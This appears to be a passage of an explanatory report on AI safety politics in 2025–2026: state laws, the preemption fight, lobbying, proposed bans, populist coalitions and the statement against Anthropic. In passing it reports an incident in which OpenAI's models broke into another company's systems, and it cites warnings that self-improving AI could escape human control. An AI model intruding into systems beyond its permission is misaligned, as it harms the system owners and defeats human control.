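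Specific harm and public anger probably mattered more than negotiation in passing California's October 2025 law on companion chatbots. Legislators acted after teenage suicides linked to chatbots, and the teenagers' parents campaigned for action. The law protects children from dangerous conversations but does not require anyone to test whether a system could help make bioweapons.

### The fight over preemption

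The industry had its best chance to undo state AI laws in the spring of 2025, when the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing them for ten years. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove this provision. In December, President Trump tried to achieve part of the same aim with an executive order instructing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the industry still wanted Congress to act.

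The Senate's 99 to 1 vote against preemption is best explained as a fight between two elites, in which the side that opposed the companies could also claim public support. The public had barely heard of preemption. The opposition came from people who were already organized: state attorneys general and governors of both parties, child safety groups, musicians' representatives, and right-wing populists such as Steve Bannon. Republican governors had their own powers to protect. Bannon's involvement suggests that populist politics helped, but through a few well-connected people who could call senators rather than through a mass of angry voters.

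The companies responded with political spending. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aimed to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Bores was the most prominent target. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that super PACs on both sides of the debate also spent on state elections. The spending is some evidence that the industry takes state laws seriously.

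The new Congress will be less likely to pass preemption if Democrats oppose it as most of them have before. But Leading the Future supports Democrats too, and some of them may accept a national law that overrides state rules if it includes its own safety requirements. President Trump could also veto any safety law that a Democratic majority passed.

### A proposed ban and a voluntary accord

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI that surpasses human abilities, pause the development of advanced systems and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

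Sanders has attacked billionaires for decades, so the bill is the nearest thing to a populist law against catastrophic risk. But populist anger alone does not explain its timing. It came within a few months of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and in the same month as Jacob Coxon's resignation and the AI executives' call for a slowdown. Sanders could therefore draw on both public resentment and the industry's own warnings. Members of Congress also introduce thousands of bills every year and pass very few, so this one is better evidence of what one group of politicians wants than of what public anger can achieve.

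On September 29, President Trump and AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed under these commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This is elite bargaining, since the companies negotiated their own obligations with a president who had rejected a slowdown earlier in September. Because the commitments are voluntary, they are not AI safety regulation.

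The accord also came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face incident and five weeks before the midterms. Either could have made the White House want to be seen acting on AI, but no public record shows which, if either, did. Public pressure was probably the main reason for the accord if the deadlines slip as soon as voters stop watching, and probably was not if the auditors start work on schedule and the government publishes demanding standards in 2027, with no election close and no new incident in the news.

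## Should advocates of AI safety rules ally with populist anger?

Advocates of AI safety rules have good reason to work with angry voters on particular laws, but less reason to join them in one broad movement. Populists have already helped stop Congress from blocking state safety laws. Most other arguments for and against an alliance are predictions. Past campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops suggest that public anger stops a technology more easily than it makes one safer.

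Some safety groups have already chosen allies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, which all worry about extinction, alongside the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The coalition also includes the Seismic Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies, which both publish research on AI and public opinion.

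### Why some advocates want an alliance

The basic argument for an alliance is that critics of AI companies have the votes to counter the companies' money. After visiting Washington in February 2026, Jasmine Sun wrote on jasmi.news that "all the money is on one side" and all the people were on the other. That exaggerates the industry's financial advantage, because Public First outspent the industry's network in the contest over Alex Bores. But safety groups can hardly expect to keep outspending some of the richest companies in the world.

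Advocates of AI safety rules struggle to draw crowds by themselves. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race attracted a couple of hundred people at most, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that bigger protests will be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He blames all of these problems on a group of billionaires who answer to nobody.

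Trippenbach and colleagues argue that AI must become a bigger public issue before politicians will stand up to the industry. They see a sign that everyday harms can achieve this in Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until August 2025, when suicides linked to chatbots were in the news. They admit that searches rise and fall with the headlines and may not lead to lasting action.

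They argue that public mobilization around everyday harms is necessary, but not sufficient, for passing laws on catastrophic AI risks. California and New York passed such laws with little public pressure, so "necessary" is too strong, though it may be true of stricter laws.

A forum post, *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, describes three ways in which hostility could slow dangerous AI even without a national law:

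- **Permission.** People with influence use it more readily when they expect public approval. Resentment of the trusts in the early 1900s encouraged both the journalists who exposed them and President Theodore Roosevelt, who broke some of them up. Employees of an AI company may likewise be more willing to reveal its secrets if they expect the public to thank them.
- **Lip service.** Companies make promises to calm the public, and activists, investors and regulators can later quote those promises back at them.
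- **Friction.** Public opposition is better at blocking things than at creating them. Even if a city council rejects a restriction on AI, companies learn that another council might pass one, and may take more care.

The evidence is strongest for friction. Voters have blocked data centers almost everywhere they had the chance. More importantly for catastrophic risk, right-wing populists helped persuade the Senate to reject preemption in July 2025. If the House's version had become law, California could not have enforced the safety law it passed two months later. However, PauseAI contributed very little compared with Steve Bannon and his allies, so the populists might well have done the same without any safety group's help.

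The evidence for the other two mechanisms is weaker. The post's example of permission is people who left OpenAI, but it credits the AI safety community's approval, not the angry public's. As for lip service, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Public hostility did not make the company keep those commitments, although critics have since used them against it.

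### The objections and the replies

The policy writer Anton Leicht makes the most detailed case against an alliance in his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Others have raised further objections. The table separates what has already happened from what the critics expect.

| Objection | What has happened | What is still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Populists will get rules that do nothing about catastrophe | Many towns have restricted data centers | Such rules will take attention from safety laws |
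| Safety advocates will lose control of the agenda | Little, since no mass movement exists yet | Broader causes will take over |
| They will lose credibility | Critics have accused them of running a paid campaign | Officials will dismiss genuine public concern too |
| Republicans will turn against safety rules | The parties have moved apart on the speed of AI | They will move apart on safety tests |
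| A ban will beat workable rules | Two members of Congress have proposed banning superintelligence | Voters will rally behind a much wider ban |
| Heated language will encourage violence | One accused attacker had joined a PauseAI chat group | An alliance with populists will lead to more attacks |

Leicht warns that many policies would satisfy people who want AI regulation without making AI much safer. For example, Sun said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that laws about data centers' water use would be a "total misallocation of legislative energy". But one kind of law does not always crowd out another. California passed its law on catastrophic risk and its law on companion chatbots within about a month of each other. Congress passes fewer laws on technology, so bills may compete more for its attention.

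Advocates who ally with a mass movement may lose control of it. Useful safety policies change as the technology does, and the movement may not keep up. Leicht imagines a movement formed around a limit on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, which he thinks would already be unworkable. Experts can quietly drop such a demand, but people who have marched for it may feel betrayed. Supporters also can't easily tell whether they are winning, because nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a law prevented, whereas road safety campaigners could count deaths. Leicht expects hostility to corporations or worries about inequality to drive the movement instead.

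A movement could avoid part of this problem by demanding an agency that can update its own rules. It would still need a common goal, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports doubts that striking screenwriters, AI researchers and opponents of data centers could agree on one.

**Credibility.** Leicht thinks the opposition to preemption worked because senators believed it was spontaneous. If safety funders pay to build a movement, he argues, their opponents can dismiss all public concern as manufactured. In September 2026, social media accounts began making a similar charge, accusing people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) blames industry insiders and political groups for much of the backlash, but accepts that many well-funded groups do promote concern about AI. The attacks followed a researcher's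 resignation rather than a mass protest, so avoiding popular politics might not have prevented them.

In August 2025, Leicht predicted in *AI & Jobs* that Democrats would find it easier than Republicans to campaign against AI. Republicans were governing during the boom and were allied with technology executives. They could also point to construction jobs at data centers, while many of the office workers at risk lived in Democratic cities. This prediction has mostly held. If safety advocates join a campaign about jobs, Republicans may come to see safety tests as a Democratic cause. Choosing allies in both parties would reduce that risk, and the party gap on safety tests is still small.

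The blog post *Artificial Debates* predicts that an ambitious politician will build a movement to ban AI. It argues that radical demands are easier to communicate than careful ones, that many frightened voters are waiting for a leader, and that nobody has told the public why companies should build AI at all. As a precedent, it notes that the United States banned alcohol for 13 years even though many people liked drinking it.

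The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act partly fits this prediction, although banning superintelligence is very different from banning the chatbots people already use. Polls give some reason to doubt the prediction, since American voters prefer safety standards even to a temporary ban on stronger AI. The post also predicts that frightened voters will mobilize instantly, but very few people in Battiston and colleagues' experiment signed a petition. Safety advocates who want a pause might welcome a popular politician demanding a ban, as long as the ban covered the most dangerous systems.

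Sun expects inflammatory language about AI to lead to violence. Experimental evidence supports a milder claim. In 2014, the political scientist Nathan Kalmoe reported that even mildly violent metaphors, such as "fighting" for a cause, increased support for political violence among people with aggressive personalities. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him about two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

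In reply, Transformer points out that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives, and argues that organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence. Sun told 80,000 Hours that unions played this role in the 20th century by bargaining with factory owners over new machines. Most office workers today have no union to do that. These comparisons make the argument plausible, but nobody has tested it on opponents of AI. Avoiding populists would not remove the danger of violence, since the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had written about extinction as well as elites.

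Leicht would rather have many narrow groups, each speaking for people with a specific concern. His model is Encode, a youth organization that worked on laws against sexual images of children. An artists' group could work on copyright, and a union on jobs. This would limit the damage if one group behaved badly, but it raises a question of honesty.

### Is it honest to campaign on jobs?

Many people who want an alliance worry most about human extinction but would rather talk to the public about jobs and children. Sherman, one of them, told Transformer that advocates "have to take side roads to get to the destination". Sun respects the AI safety community's honesty but thinks it gives too little thought to its audience, and says "there are multiple ways to say a true thing".

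Others in the community set stricter limits. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests uniting people around a concern about concentrated power that safety advocates really share with populists, while being open about the wider agenda. *The current AI strategic landscape* calls for a movement that engages everyone without pretending to share their politics.

Having several reasons for a policy is normal. A doctor might support a sugar tax to prevent diabetes but tell voters that it will pay for schools, which is honest if the tax will fund them. The philosopher Micah Schwartzman defended a similar standard in *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011), under which people may publicly give a reason other than their main one if they sincerely believe that it justifies the policy.

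By this standard, whether a campaign is honest depends on what the proposed law would do. Someone who fears extinction can honestly say that testing chatbots before release would protect teenagers, if they think that alone justifies requiring the tests. Telling workers that tests for bioweapon risks will save their jobs would be dishonest, because the tests wouldn't do that. A campaign could also mislead people without saying anything false, by describing layoffs at length and then asking for signatures on a bill about bioweapons.

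Recruiting members requires more openness than winning a single vote. Someone who gives an organization time and money because of layoffs has an interest in knowing whether its leaders would trade job protections for a testing law. Leicht's narrow groups could fall short of that openness. He likes that the public would not identify them as mainly about safety, and says they could provide "cloud cover" for safety policy. That would be honest if an artists' group really worked for artists and disclosed its funders, but much harder to defend if the group existed mainly to help pass a law on something else.

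Openness is also prudent because opponents are already looking into who pays for AI safety campaigns. The Seismic report lays out its strategy publicly, so advocates who followed it in secret would probably be found out before long.

### Nuclear power, modified crops and cars

Anger at the nuclear industry had very different effects in different countries. In 1986, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared antinuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. American and West German protesters could use courts and licensing procedures to delay plants and raise their costs. The more centralized French state kept building despite large protests. This fits the idea of friction, but it also suggests that angry protesters need institutions they can use to block something.

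Public hostility also helped make American reactors safer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry created an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited the institute with major improvements in safety. Companies cooperated because they feared that another accident at any plant would turn the public against all of them. AI companies could come to fear each other's accidents for the same reason, although the nuclear industry acted only after a serious one.

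Germany's closure of nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident shows how stopping a technology can do harm. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that the closures cost the country €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution, because coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. An AI ban in one country could similarly move development to another with weaker rules.

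Opposition to genetically modified crops also reduced use of the technology and led to some badly aimed rules. In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), Rachel Schurman and William Munro describe how European activists pressed supermarkets to drop modified ingredients. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years from 1998. Yet in 2016 the US National Academies found no good evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to health than other foods. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim's 2014 review of studies from around the world found that modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%.

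Europe's rules depended more on how breeders had altered a plant than on whether it was dangerous. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that the strict rules covered gene-edited plants, while plants with random mutations from radiation or chemicals remained exempt. Rules for AI could go wrong in the same way if they covered everything called "AI" regardless of what each system could do.

Approval also became expensive. Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues estimated in 2007 that approval for a new type of genetically modified corn cost companies roughly $6 million to $15 million. Monsanto, the activists' main target, could afford that far more easily than a university or a small firm. Populists who want to weaken large AI companies could make the same mistake by supporting rules that smaller competitors are less able to afford.

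American cars in the 1960s are a fairer test of anger at a technology that really is dangerous than nuclear power or modified crops, because most experts thought the public overestimated the dangers of those two. In 1966, General Motors admitted to the Senate that it had hired detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, who had written a book about unsafe cars. The scandal helped Congress pass a law that year requiring federal safety standards.

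In this case, anger at a company produced a well-aimed law, partly because critics had already explained how to make cars safer. But Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that regulators later retreated from setting new standards, partly because of defeats in court, and turned to recalls, which did less for safety. Safety advocates who hope to use a scandal at an AI company would therefore need a good bill ready beforehand and enough political support afterwards to defend the regulator.

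### The statement against Anthropic

An unusual coalition led by the Center for AI Safety formed around *The MisAnthropic Statement* in November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of racing to build self-improving AI after warning that such AI could escape human control. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

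The signers include Nate Soares, whose book warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf also signed, and so did Sherman, despite his earlier split with the organizers. Constantin reports that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said "people in this coalition disagree on almost everything".

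The statement combines fear of catastrophe with a complaint about a self-serving elite. Max Tegmark went further in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), accusing Anthropic of "endangering everyone to enrich themselves". But the signers it features are mostly professors, founders and heads of organizations, so the coalition is better evidence that experts can work together against a company than that they can ally with angry voters.

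It does not ask for any particular rule, which probably made it easier to sign. It criticizes Anthropic for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", which a safety researcher could take to mean rules too weak to restrain Anthropic, and an open-source developer could take to mean rules so strict that only large companies could follow them. The organizers made the first complaint, accusing Anthropic of weakening safety bills. They have a point about some bills, but Anthropic also endorsed California's safety law in 2025.

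Anthropic still raised more than $81 billion in its share sale, a record, although investors had only a day to react to the statement. The statement's effect on public opinion is unknown. Damaging Anthropic's reputation could also hurt some campaigns for safety rules that the company helps fund. The organizers would presumably reply that advocates should not depend on a company they want to regulate.

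Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute and another signer, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI and to push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Verdon would probably oppose that law. The coalition could agree on what was wrong with Anthropic but would likely split over a bill to fix it.
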